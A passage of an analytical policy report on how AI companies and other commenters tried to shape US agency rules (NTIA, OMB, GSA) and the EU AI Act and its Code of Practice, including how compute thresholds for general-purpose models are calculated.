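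OpenAI also proposed less regulation than it had in June 2023, when it supported licences for the most capable models. In March 2024 it did not mention licences and strongly supported the voluntary approach of the new US AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of CAISI. A voluntary norm puts some pressure on competitors, but they can ignore it. OpenAI's suggestions for dealing with open models that proved dangerous were mostly measures for others to carry out, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These positions are not what one would expect from a company trying to shut down open-weight competitors.

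Hugging Face made the clearest request that would have burdened the other side. It proposed extra scrutiny, including cybersecurity audits, for models that need a lot of cloud computing because they are large or widely used. Most of the burden would have fallen on companies such as OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, which served models to huge numbers of customers. Hugging Face had a sensible reason, since a flaw in a model that millions of people use can do more harm than one in a model that few people can run. Google's reason for requesting a waiting period was no worse, so anyone who treats one of these requests as strategic should treat the other the same way.

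Meta's requests are harder to classify. It wanted as few limits on open models as possible and wanted closed models held to the same standards, which plainly suited it. It also pointed NTIA to industry objections to know-your-customer duties for cloud providers, the checks that Microsoft had asked for in 2023. People who download Llama often run it on rented computers, so the cloud provider may be the only company able to notice misuse. The checks could have made Llama less attractive to users, even though Meta would not have had to carry them out.

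The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz directly accused some AI companies of strategic motives. According to the Open Source Initiative's summary, its filing warned NTIA about general claims that open models are risky, especially from AI companies "seeking to insulate themselves from market competition". The firm had its own stake because it invests in AI start-ups, many of which save money by building on free weights. Neither OpenAI nor Google asked for a ban on the open models then available, and the summary of Microsoft's filing records no such request. API sellers were not using their trade associations to make the request for them either. BSA, a software trade association that counts Microsoft among its members, asked NTIA to avoid restrictions on open models, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce dismissed "unsubstantiated concerns" about them.

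The Center for AI Policy, a nonprofit with no models to sell, made a much plainer request for restrictions. In its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), it asked the government to prevent the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Commercial rivalry does not explain that position, so rivalry can't be the only reason to want such a rule.

The test has two weaknesses. First, API sellers may have had little to fear from open models in early 2024, and so little reason to oppose them. Meta cited Llama 2 beating GPT-3 on many benchmarks as evidence of how fast open models were improving, but GPT-3 dated from 2020 and OpenAI had since released GPT-4. Second, open release was popular with software developers, who are the API sellers' customers, and a public call for a ban would have angered many of them. The docket is therefore evidence against the simple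 claim that closed companies tried to outlaw open competition in 2024, but it does not rule out that Google and OpenAI were preparing to push for limits on stronger models later.

### NTIA's conclusion

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024) recommended no restrictions for the time being. NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence, including how long open models take to match the abilities of the leading closed ones, and to be ready to act, possibly by limiting access. NTIA also wanted the government to encourage audits and disclosures for both open and closed models, and to require them where appropriate.

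NTIA based its analysis on marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add to what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other existing technology. Meta, Google and researchers from Stanford and Princeton had all recommended something similar. The approach keeps regulators from blaming open models for dangers that would exist without them. Its drawback, which NTIA admitted, is that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. That may be soon enough for a closed model, but it would be too late if the weights had already been published.

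The outcome was close to what Meta wanted in the short term, and it left room for the later limits Google had in mind. But this does not show that either company persuaded NTIA. In its February request, NTIA had already described "gradients" of openness and asked how the risks of open models compared with those of closed ones. On March 21, six days before Google and OpenAI filed, NTIA's head, Davidson, said in a speech that the agency had learned the importance of focusing on marginal risks.

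### Did NTIA listen to the commenters?

In *Talking to a Brick Wall*, Aaronson (2025) studied how NTIA ran this consultation. She listed the respondents and removed duplicates, which reduced NTIA's count of 332 comments to 326. She then sorted the commenters by how they described themselves.

| Commenter | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 | 74% |
| Companies | 30 | 9% |
| Think tanks and research groups | 25 | 8% |
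| Nonprofits and charities | 17 | 5% |
| Trade associations | 9 | 3% |
| Other | 4 | 1% |

About a third of the individuals were anonymous. Most named commenters had a direct stake in the issue, and Aaronson found very few who wrote as consumers. By her count, NTIA asked 52 questions, and most people answered only one or two. Databricks was one of the few to answer them all, which is easier for a company with policy staff than for a member of the public.

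Aaronson judged NTIA's conduct on the International Association for Public Participation's scale, which runs from informing the public, through consulting, involving and collaborating with it, to empowering it to decide. She concluded that NTIA had informed and consulted its usual constituents but done little more. In her reading, NTIA barely referred to the comments in its final report and did not show how they had affected its advice. Davidson's March 21 speech was the only sign she found that NTIA had considered the feedback, and he gave it before the comment period ended. When she tried to interview staff about the process, NTIA arranged a discussion for October 2024 and then cancelled it.

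NTIA, by contrast, said it had based its findings "in large part" on the comments and on other outreach, including two public events. Aaronson found no evidence of round tables, though she allowed that NTIA might have held some. Open Source Initiative's *OSI’s responds to NTIA on widely available AI models* (2024) describes one such meeting, a listening session that NTIA staff held with nonprofits that February. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had commented, also credited the open comment process with informing the report, but getting the recommendation it wanted may have inclined it to view the process favorably.

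Aaronson focused more on the process than on the content of the comments, and did not trace individual requests into NTIA's recommendations. Her study is therefore good evidence that NTIA failed to explain itself, but much weaker evidence that the comments made no difference. NTIA had no legal duty to answer anyone, since this was a request for comment. But its silence makes it hard to tell whether Meta's 47-page filing had more influence than a one-page comment from an anonymous engineer.

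### When the products changed

In its filing, OpenAI was candid about why it has changed how it releases models. After initial concerns about misuse, it released the full weights of GPT-2 in stages. In 2020 it offered GPT-3 only through an API, so that sales would fund its research and it could respond to misuse more easily. To show the value of that control, it told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its models. It couldn't have done this if they had been running the models on their own machines.

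In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI had recommended this kind of test to NTIA 17 months earlier, when it had no such product to test, which is some evidence that it held the principle before it needed it. The principle was also easy to keep, because OpenAI had told NTIA that the best American AI ecosystem would include both open weights and APIs, and no later decision about its own products could have contradicted that position.

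Meta moved the other way. In 2024 it told NTIA that open foundation models were generally safer because outsiders could find and fix their flaws. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that year that open source was more secure and likely to prevail. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source.

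Meta had allowed for this in its comment to NTIA, which said that it was "not dogmatic" about openness, that not every model should be open, and that releasing a model might not make business sense "at first, or even at all" given the cost of training. Its commitment to openness was thus always weaker than its general argument for it. Yet if outside scrutiny makes models safer, a more powerful model should need more of it, and Zuckerberg did not explain why the argument would stop applying at some level of capability. He cited no test result or incident that had changed his mind. Rising costs and the wish to earn something from an expensive model explain the change at least as well as new evidence about safety does. The change concerned Meta's plans for its own models, and Zuckerberg did not ask for limits on anyone else's.

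## OMB's rules for federal use and purchase of AI

Unlike NTIA, OMB can bind federal agencies, and its memoranda affect software companies through the agencies' contracts. An agency that must test and document its AI needs information from the supplier. It can require that information in the contract, and a company that refuses to provide it may lose the sale.

On November 1, 2023, OMB published a draft memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and took comments until December 5. OMB (2024) issued the final version, M-24-10, under the same title the following March. OMB also asked for views on how agencies should buy AI, which it covered in a second memorandum, M-24-18, later that year. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced both memoranda with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. That December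 OMB added M-26-04, on buying "unbiased" language models.

The M-24-10 docket is unusually informative because OMB published a draft, a final text and an explanation of the differences. *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) summarizes the 208 submissions OMB received and gives reasons for accepting or refusing many of the requests. Readers can therefore check which requests succeeded, which was hard to do with NTIA's consultations. But OMB generally referred to "some commenters" without naming them, so readers can't tell from the explanation whose comments persuaded OMB.

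### How OMB narrowed its definitions

OMB's draft set extra requirements for two categories of AI. "Safety-impacting" AI could affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. "Rights-impacting" AI could affect people's civil rights, their opportunities in areas such as jobs and housing, or their access to important services. For both categories, an agency would have to assess the system's likely impact, test it in realistic conditions, have it reviewed by officials who had not helped develop it, and keep monitoring it. For rights-impacting AI, the agency would also have to check for discrimination, consult the people affected, tell individuals when AI had influenced a decision about them, and in many cases let them appeal or opt out. Agencies would have to stop using any system that didn't meet these requirements by the deadline.

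The definitions therefore determined which products an agency could use easily and which would require months of work. OMB also listed uses it presumed fell into one category or the other, from running dams to screening tenants. An agency's chief AI officer could remove a particular system from its category after a written risk assessment.

The definition of rights-impacting AI changed between the draft and the final text, as did the test for the listed uses.

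| Element | Draft, November 2023 | Final text, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the AI's output | "a basis for decision or action" | "a principal basis for a decision or action" |
| Who is affected | An individual or a community | "a specific individual or entity" |
| Kind of effect | "legal, material, or similarly significant" | "legal, material, binding, or similarly significant" |
| Services covered | "critical resources or services" | "critical government resources or services" |
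| Test for the listed uses | AI that would "control or meaningfully influence" the outcome | AI that would "control or significantly influence" the outcome |

The word "principal" matters most. Suppose an official who decides disability claims uses AI to find the relevant pages in a long medical file. Under the draft, the search results were arguably a basis for the decision, so the agency would have had to offer notice, appeals and perhaps an opt-out. Under the final text, the medical evidence is the principal basis, so the search tool probably falls outside the definition. Software that scores each claim is still covered if its score usually determines the decision.

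Trade associations had asked for this kind of change. In *Submission of the Software & Information Industry Association* (2023), SIIA asked OMB on behalf of nearly 400 companies to exclude AI that was "incidental or accessory" to a decision. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) warned that the draft definition could capture uses that were not high-risk. Government Executive's *Experts warn that OMB’s AI guidance could slow federal adoption* (2023) quotes a similar objection from the Information Technology Industry Council, another trade association. The council and SIIA both told OMB, in nearly identical sentences, that it was "defining virtually all applications as high-risk". The two associations had probably coordinated, so their comments may not count as independent opinions.

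Nearly every company that sells AI to the government gains from a narrower definition, but the change favored makers of general office software, which include some of the largest technology companies, over makers of scoring systems. A general assistant that drafts, searches and summarizes will seldom be the principal basis for a decision about someone, while a specialist product that scores loan applicants or predicts crime often will be. The change also helped small companies with modest tools for handling documents.

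People with nothing to sell made the same request, so self-interest is not its only explanation. In a joint letter, Stanford RegLab (2023) researchers and former officials, including Jennifer Pahlka, a former US deputy chief technology officer, urged OMB to narrow and clarify the definition. They worried that it would slow repairs to benefit systems that were already failing people. One of their examples was the Postal Service, which has used machines to read handwritten digits since the 1960s and could not let each sender opt out.

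Other commenters disagreed. The Center for American Progress (2023), a think tank, praised the draft definitions as thoughtful. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit quoted by Government Executive, had the opposite worry from the trade associations, that officials would fail to recognize high-risk uses. The final wording makes that mistake easier. OMB defined "automation bias" as the tendency to give too much weight to automated suggestions. An official who approves almost everything a system recommends may still believe the decision is mainly their own, and the agency may then classify the system as low-risk.

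OMB refused several other requests to narrow the categories. SIIA wanted safety-impacting AI to cover only threats to life or serious physical injury, but OMB kept mental health, the environment and critical infrastructure in the definition. SIIA also argued at length for lighter treatment of educational software, which many of its members make, but nearly all the education uses stayed on the list. OMB removed a few uses, such as virtual-reality training at work, and added others, such as detecting gunshots and copying a person's voice without consent. It did drop the vague phrase "surveillance-related" from the law enforcement category, as SIIA had suggested.

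M-25-21, which replaced M-24-10, merged the two categories into one, called "high-impact AI", but kept the industry's main gain, the narrower "principal basis" test. The new administration left this wording in place even though it disagreed with much of its predecessor's AI policy.

### Documentation and testing

The draft directed agencies to document the origin and quality of the data behind a system. Commenters objected that nobody could do this exhaustively for models trained on huge datasets, and that it would expose trade secrets. SIIA called a company's collection of training data a commercial secret and asked OMB to rely on tests of the finished system or, failing that, on summaries of the data.

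OMB replied that it thought asking only for "sufficient descriptive information" met the concern. That phrase was already in the draft, so it wasn't a concession to the commenters. The final text was stricter in other respects, requiring agencies to record how the data had been collected and prepared, including the origin of any data used to train, fine-tune or operate the system. But OMB removed separate items on the reliability of the data's source and on errors in the data. It refused to ignore vendors' data altogether because research had shown that flawed training data affects how a system performs.

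A lighter documentation rule protects established developers, whose datasets are valuable partly because competitors can't see them. It may help start-ups just as much, because a small company that builds a product on someone else's model often can't tell an agency what went into the model unless the developer shares that information.

The final text on access for testing was convenient for companies that sell closed models. OMB added that an agency without access to a system's code, model or data must test it in other ways, such as by sending it queries or by giving the vendor test data and collecting the results. Vendors could therefore pass the required test without opening their models to the agency. A weakness of the second method is that it lets the vendor run the test. OMB advised agencies to make sure that vendors were not training their systems on the test data.

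OMB also changed a recommendation on contracts for generative AI. The draft encouraged agencies to require "external AI red teaming", while the final text encouraged them to require the results of "internal or external testing and evaluation", including red-teaming. A large developer with its own red team could satisfy the new version without outside testers. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had asked NTIA to support compulsory outside red-teaming for advanced models, so the change went against what at least one leading developer had said it wanted.

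OMB's documentation advice required little new from the leading developers. Both the draft and final versions suggested that agencies obtain model cards or system cards, which OpenAI had already published for two of its systems. The suggestion was in the draft before OMB asked for comments, so the comments did not produce this match. Regulators often borrow practices that companies have already developed, so a rule can match a company's practice without any lobbying.

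### Certification, data rights and new entrants

Many commenters wanted vendors to prove compliance once, with every agency accepting the result. Some proposed using FedRAMP, the federal program that reviews the security of cloud services and produces evidence that agencies can reuse.

OMB rejected the FedRAMP proposal. FedRAMP mostly checks security controls that apply regardless of how an agency uses a service, while the risk of an AI system depends on its use. OMB gave the example of software that summarizes text. An error matters much more if the text is a veteran's application for benefits than if it is a news article, so one approval could not cover both uses.

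The proposal would have given companies that already had FedRAMP authorization mainly a head start. They could have added evidence about AI to a process they knew, while a newcomer would have had to complete the whole security review first. But a newcomer that sells a cloud service to agencies usually needs FedRAMP anyway, and a single central approval would have saved it from having to persuade each agency separately.

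OMB adopted a less ambitious version of the idea, promising to coordinate a council of agencies' chief AI officers that would share templates, example documents and advice on testing. This helps small vendors most, because the cost of paperwork varies little with a vendor's size. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and SIIA also asked OMB to align its rules with NIST's risk framework. OMB encouraged agencies to use the framework and to put relevant NIST standards into contracts for generative AI, which can make a voluntary standard a condition of sale.

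OMB's advice on data rights was better for new entrants than for incumbents. It told agencies to keep sufficient rights to their data and to any improvements a vendor made to it, such as cleaning and labeling. An agency that holds those rights can take the improved data to a competing vendor. OMB also advised agencies to stop vendors from using federal information without permission to improve their commercial products. Without that restriction, the company that won the first contract could use what it learned from government data to win the next one.

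SIIA made one request that could hurt large incumbents. It asked OMB to encourage agencies to use cloud systems that work with several providers, and OMB's final text gave AI that runs "across multiple cloud environments" as an example of good purchasing. A cloud company that already hosts an agency's data would prefer that the agency's AI run only on its service. But SIIA's membership is broad, and many software companies would gain if they could sell to an agency regardless of which cloud it used.

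Some commenters asked for model contract clauses, which would help companies without a team of procurement lawyers. OMB left contract language for its later work on purchasing. In its 2024 request, summarized in Mondaq's *OMB Issues Memo to Guide Agency Use of AI*, OMB returned to the same disputes. It asked about access to vendors' documentation, data, code and models, whether vendors or agencies should do the testing, and how to protect the government's data rights without taking a vendor's intellectual property.

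### The contract clause that GSA proposed in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) went further and drafted binding contract language. GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a system of long-term contracts through which agencies buy commercial products and services. On March 6, 2026, it proposed clause GSAR 552.239-7001, "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems".

According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), the proposed clause contained six main duties, starting with disclosure of the AI systems a contractor used, and GSA could add it to existing contracts. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026) explains that the clause applied both to companies that sold AI and to companies that used it in their contract work. A consulting firm that had never sold software could therefore have come under the clause because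 its staff used a chatbot.

Established vendors had a particular reason to object. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) notes that the clause would have overridden a seller's commercial terms on AI, even those the government had already accepted. GSA also wanted a licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". AI developers' terms of service commonly forbid some lawful uses of their models, and this licence would have made those limits hard to enforce against the government. The draft also prohibited AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

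Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) points out that GSA proposed the clause through its process for updating Schedule contracts instead of notice-and-comment rulemaking. GSA gave companies only two weeks to respond. After industry requests, it extended the deadline to April 3 and left the clause out of the next update, according to Mondaq's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026).

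In June GSA published a revised clause that gave contractors much of the protection they lacked under the first. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the main changes:

- GSA replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for language models that US-incorporated companies develop, manage and operate.
- It pulled back from the licence for any lawful purpose.
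- Contractors no longer had to reveal trade secrets in their documentation, and kept express protection for data they had before the contract.
- GSA had to give written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause.
- The clause capped what a contractor could owe for the cost of decommissioning a system.

The original ban was the part of the clause most likely to raise rivals' costs. It would have protected American model developers from foreign competition and burdened any contractor whose product contained a foreign model, including start-ups that used free foreign weights. The preference still favors American developers but gives these contractors some flexibility. The new wording may also help some foreign-owned companies, because it depends on where a company is incorporated, while the old wording excluded anything under foreign control.

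The other changes benefit both large and small vendors. Trade-secret protection is most valuable to developers with valuable secrets. The cap on liability probably matters more to a small company, because one large bill could bankrupt it.

Industry pressure is more clearly linked to the agency's response here than in the OMB docket. The accounting firm BDO writes in *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* that GSA responded to industry concerns about the clause's breadth by seeking wider views before formal rulemaking. Contractors also had leverage that ordinary commenters lack, since they could refuse to sell on the proposed terms.

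Companies that already sell to the government were well represented in this consultation. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), in *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, told GSA that its members account for a significant percentage of sales through GSA contracts. A start-up that has never held such a contract has less reason to follow a Schedule update and might not have noticed a two-week comment period. The association, since renamed the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), filed again on August 3, in *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*. By then, GSA had changed the clause's title to refer only to data within large language models, a much smaller category than the "Artificial Intelligence Systems" of the March draft.

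## EU rules for general-purpose AI models

OMB and GSA influence AI companies through contracts, but the European Commission can fine them under the AI Act. Companies therefore cared a great deal about whether the duties would fall on the developer of a general-purpose model or on the business that uses the model for something risky. They argued about this while EU lawmakers drafted the Act, while experts wrote the accompanying code of practice, and again when the Commission decided where to draw the line between models. Throughout, the Commission had to consult, but unlike an American agency making a binding rule, it did not have to answer each significant comment.

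### What businesses wanted in 2020

The Commission ran its broadest consultation on AI from February to June 2020, a year before it proposed the Act. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) used the responses to compare businesses with other respondents in *AI Regulation in the European Union*. They started with 1,216 submissions and removed 460 that did not identify the sender, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. Companies and business associations sent 201 of the remaining 505.

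The Commission's questionnaire asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they worried about six possible harms from AI and how important they considered six possible legal requirements, such as record-keeping and human oversight. Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of answers and estimated the typical score for each kind of respondent.

| Respondent | Concern about AI | Importance of mandatory requirements |
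|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Nongovernmental organizations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses wanted laxer rules than the other groups, but they still rated binding requirements as important. Technology companies wanted about the same strictness as other businesses. They seemed to worry less, by about 0.4 points, although the difference was only weakly significant. The gap between businesses and other respondents was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors, where businesses have more to gain from permissive rules.

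These results count against the idea that companies simply opposed regulation. They are weaker evidence about strategy, because the questions covered how important each requirement was but not who should have to meet it. A model developer could give human oversight a 5 while expecting its customers to provide it.

Researchers have to read the written answers to find out who wanted whom to pay, but large consultations produce too many to read by hand. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this and tests it on a 2025 consultation about the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law. A language model lists the topics in each passage and copies a quotation to support each one. From 4,322 submissions, it produced 15,368 topic labels and 20,951 quotations, and 99.1% of the quotations matched the original text. It also found concerns, such as age verification,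 that were outside the Commission's own categories.

The tool would probably do worse on company filings. About 94% of the submissions were short web-form responses, while companies tend to send long documents. The filter that selects document passages for the model works poorly on tables and itemized policy recommendations, where companies often put their requests. The output shows which topics a commenter raised, but not whether the commenter wanted stricter or looser rules.

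### Developers or deployers?

The Commission's original April 2021 proposal put strict requirements on a specific list of high-risk uses, such as biometric identification and running critical infrastructure. As Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023) points out, the proposal did not deal with general-purpose AI. In June 2022, France proposed to change this. It then held the presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws. The French text would have exempted a developer that excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless the developer had good reason to think people might misuse the system anyway.

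OpenAI responded that September in a white paper to EU officials. It argued that its language model GPT-3 was not high-risk "by itself", and worried that the French text would cover all its general-purpose systems by default. It also pointed out that, under the misuse clause, a developer that investigated misuse would find reasons to expect it and could lose the exemption, while a developer that never looked would keep it.

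OpenAI proposed replacement wording that would exempt a developer that excluded high-risk uses, periodically assessed how people might misuse the system, and took reasonable steps against the risks it found. OpenAI said it already did all three, so the conditions closely matched its own account of its existing practice. A developer that published its model's weights would have found the last condition harder to meet, though how much harder depends on what counts as "reasonable".

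The white paper contained several smaller requests of the same kind:

- The European Parliament was considering whether to treat systems that write human-sounding text as high-risk. OpenAI preferred a duty of transparency, which a developer could meet by being able to confirm that its system had made a given piece of content. It could already do this for images from DALL-E.
- Developers should be able to make safety updates without a new formal assessment, provided they withdrew any update that turned out to be harmful. OpenAI updated its systems constantly.
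- The high-risk category for hiring should cover AI that makes the decision or is "a primary input" to it, but not AI that helps to write a job advertisement. OMB's later "principal basis" test drew a similar line.

Microsoft and Google had already lobbied for a similar division of duties. Both wanted the strictest requirements to fall on companies that set out to apply AI to a high-risk use, according to *TIME* reporting quoted in eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Lobbied* (2023). Their argument has some merit, since a hospital knows how it will use a model and the developer often doesn't, but the hospital can't inspect the training data or repair the model. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes the companies' position as an attempt to evade responsibility by passing it to "downstream deployers". If the companies had a commercial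 motive, it was more to shift costs to their customers than to raise costs for their rivals.

By October 2023 the negotiators were considering separate tiers for very capable models and for general-purpose systems with many users. Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) opposed most of this. Google wanted the Act to regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications, and a code of practice, written with industry, to cover the most advanced models. It called computing power a poor measure of risk and preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars. It also thought compulsory red-teaming by outsiders was disproportionate, and suggested that developers disclose their methods but not their results.

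Google was right that two models can use the same computing power and receive very different amounts of safety work, and that better algorithms let smaller models catch up. It cited LLaMA and Mistral 7B as small models that performed surprisingly well, both from open-weight competitors that a compute threshold might have missed. Google took much the same view of thresholds when it wrote to NTIA five months later. Google and Anthropic took opposite positions on outside testing, although they agreed that there were too few qualified testers.

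The final Act, which entered into force in August 2024, treats general-purpose models as a separate category. A developer that puts one on the EU market must document it, give information to businesses that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced models and could significantly affect the EU market. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers of free and open-source models below the 10^25 threshold can skip some of the documentation.

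OpenAI avoided having its models classed as high-risk by default, but the Act still put duties on developers themselves. Google got the code of practice it wanted but not the scope it preferred, and the Act included a compute threshold that Google had opposed. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* credits OpenAI with winning the argument about the high-risk category. This claim goes further than the evidence supports, because larger companies had asked for much the same thing. OpenAI told *TIME* that policymakers had requested its views and that it had described how it deployed systems safely.

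Not all campaigners blame the American companies for the outcome. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) concludes that two European start-ups, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, "tipped the scales" through the French and German governments. It also reports that 78% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. That figure is good evidence that companies had access to officials, but not of what they said in the meetings or whether it changed the text.

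### Writing the Code of Practice

The Act describes developers' duties only in general terms, so it provides for a voluntary code of practice they can follow to show they comply. The European Commission chose 13 independent experts to write it, starting in September 2024, and about 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part. According to the Commission, participants could comment on drafts in working-group meetings or in writing within two weeks. Model developers also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the groups.

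Critics thought this gave the developers too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group, interviewed participants, studied lobbying papers and concluded that technology companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and had weakened the rules (Euronews, 2025). Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that a few leading American companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the two groups complained about conflicts of interest in the drafting to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates EU institutions.

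The Commission called the process inclusive and transparent. It explained in *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024) that developers had separate workshops because the Code was meant mainly for them. That is a fair reason to hold the workshops, since a voluntary code is of little use if nobody signs it, but it doesn't explain why some companies would see a draft before everyone else.

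The draft code moved toward what developers wanted. In a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The experts wrote in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that feedback had led to "substantial changes". Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act objected that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary". Twelve digital trade associations called the third draft a step in the right direction, but an insufficient one.

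After the final code of practice came out in July 2025, Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said that "model providers obtained important concessions" (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). He was also taking credit for stronger text on rights and copyright, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate what the companies had won.

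### How the Code compares with companies' own policies

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and much of it was familiar to their developers. By 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both tied safeguards to how dangerous a model's capabilities were. Google, Microsoft and Meta had published similar documents.

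| Duty in the final Code | Companies' practice before it | What the Code added |
|---|---|---|
| Assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation | OpenAI and Anthropic tested for help with biological weapons, among other dangers | Manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its framework in April 2025 |
| Use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator | OpenAI and Anthropic used outside testers of their own choosing | A general duty in place of a choice |
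| Report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office | Companies published some incidents when they chose to | A regulator to report to, and deadlines that depend on the harm |

The match was partly deliberate. In its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the AI Office said that the Code would "align with emerging industry best practices". The companies' policies concentrated on catastrophic risks and mostly left out discrimination and other harms to people's rights. The third draft of the Code made assessing many such harms voluntary, which brought the compulsory part closer to the companies' policies.

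Smaller European developers had most reason to worry about the cost. The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* disputed the claim that the draft safety section was friendly to newcomers, and said complying would take significant money and staff. The concern is reasonable, but a company that can afford to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP is not small in the usual sense. The burden would fall mainly on companies like Mistral, which competes near the frontier with far less money than Google.

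Mistral signed the Code of Practice anyway. *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a page by one of the participants, lists Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic as committed to signing by July 30, 2025. Amazon also signed. Google's Kent Walker said at the time that the Act and the Code could still slow AI in Europe. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the copyright provisions as overreach.

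Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta had privately made a similar objection to the second draft, so it did not invent the objection to justify its refusal. Its open-weight models also gave it a commercial reason to refuse. But xAI also released weights and accepted the safety chapter, so that reason can't fully explain Meta's decision.

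A company that does not sign the code of practice must still obey the Act. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, says such a company has to show the AI Office how it complies and may receive more requests for information. Signatories also got extra time in practice. Microsoft had asked for a grace period starting on August 2, 2025, when the duties began to apply. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that for the first year the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith. The Commission's power to impose fines began on August 2, 2026.

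### Which models count

The Act defines a general-purpose model too loosely for a developer to know whether its own model qualifies. In April 2025 the AI Office proposed to presume that a model qualifies if it generates text or images and took more than 10^22 FLOP to train. The European Commission's final *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) raised the threshold to 10^23. A model above the threshold can still fall outside the category if it does only one thing, such as transcribing speech.

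The Commission gave a technical reason for the change. Its examples of models below 10^23 came from academic groups and nonprofits that had trained them only for research, and it decided that such models did not represent what the Act should cover. The largest developers gained almost nothing, since their main models were far above both figures.

A developer can estimate training compute in two ways. One is to multiply the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed it actually used. A thousand chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, running for 30 days at 40%, perform about 10^24 FLOP. The other way uses an approximation for large language models of the usual design:

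C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters the model uses at each step and D is the number of tokens, the words or pieces of words in the training data. Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The model's training compute is between 10^23 and 10^25 floating-point operations, so the developer must document the model and meet the other basic duties. The developer does not have to assess systemic risk unless the Commission designates the model.

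### When a company modifies someone else's model

Many European companies adapt existing models instead of training their own, so the rule for modifiers affects far more businesses than the thresholds for developers do. Suppose a start-up fine-tunes the model above on 10 billion tokens of legal documents:

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1 × 10^10) = 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP

Under the April draft, anyone who modified a model took on a developer's basic duties if they used more than a third of the 10^22 FLOP threshold, or roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The start-up would have exceeded that limit. The final guidelines instead set the limit at a third of the compute used to train the original model. That model took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the limit is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The start-up used one five-hundredth of that and therefore has none of a developer's duties.

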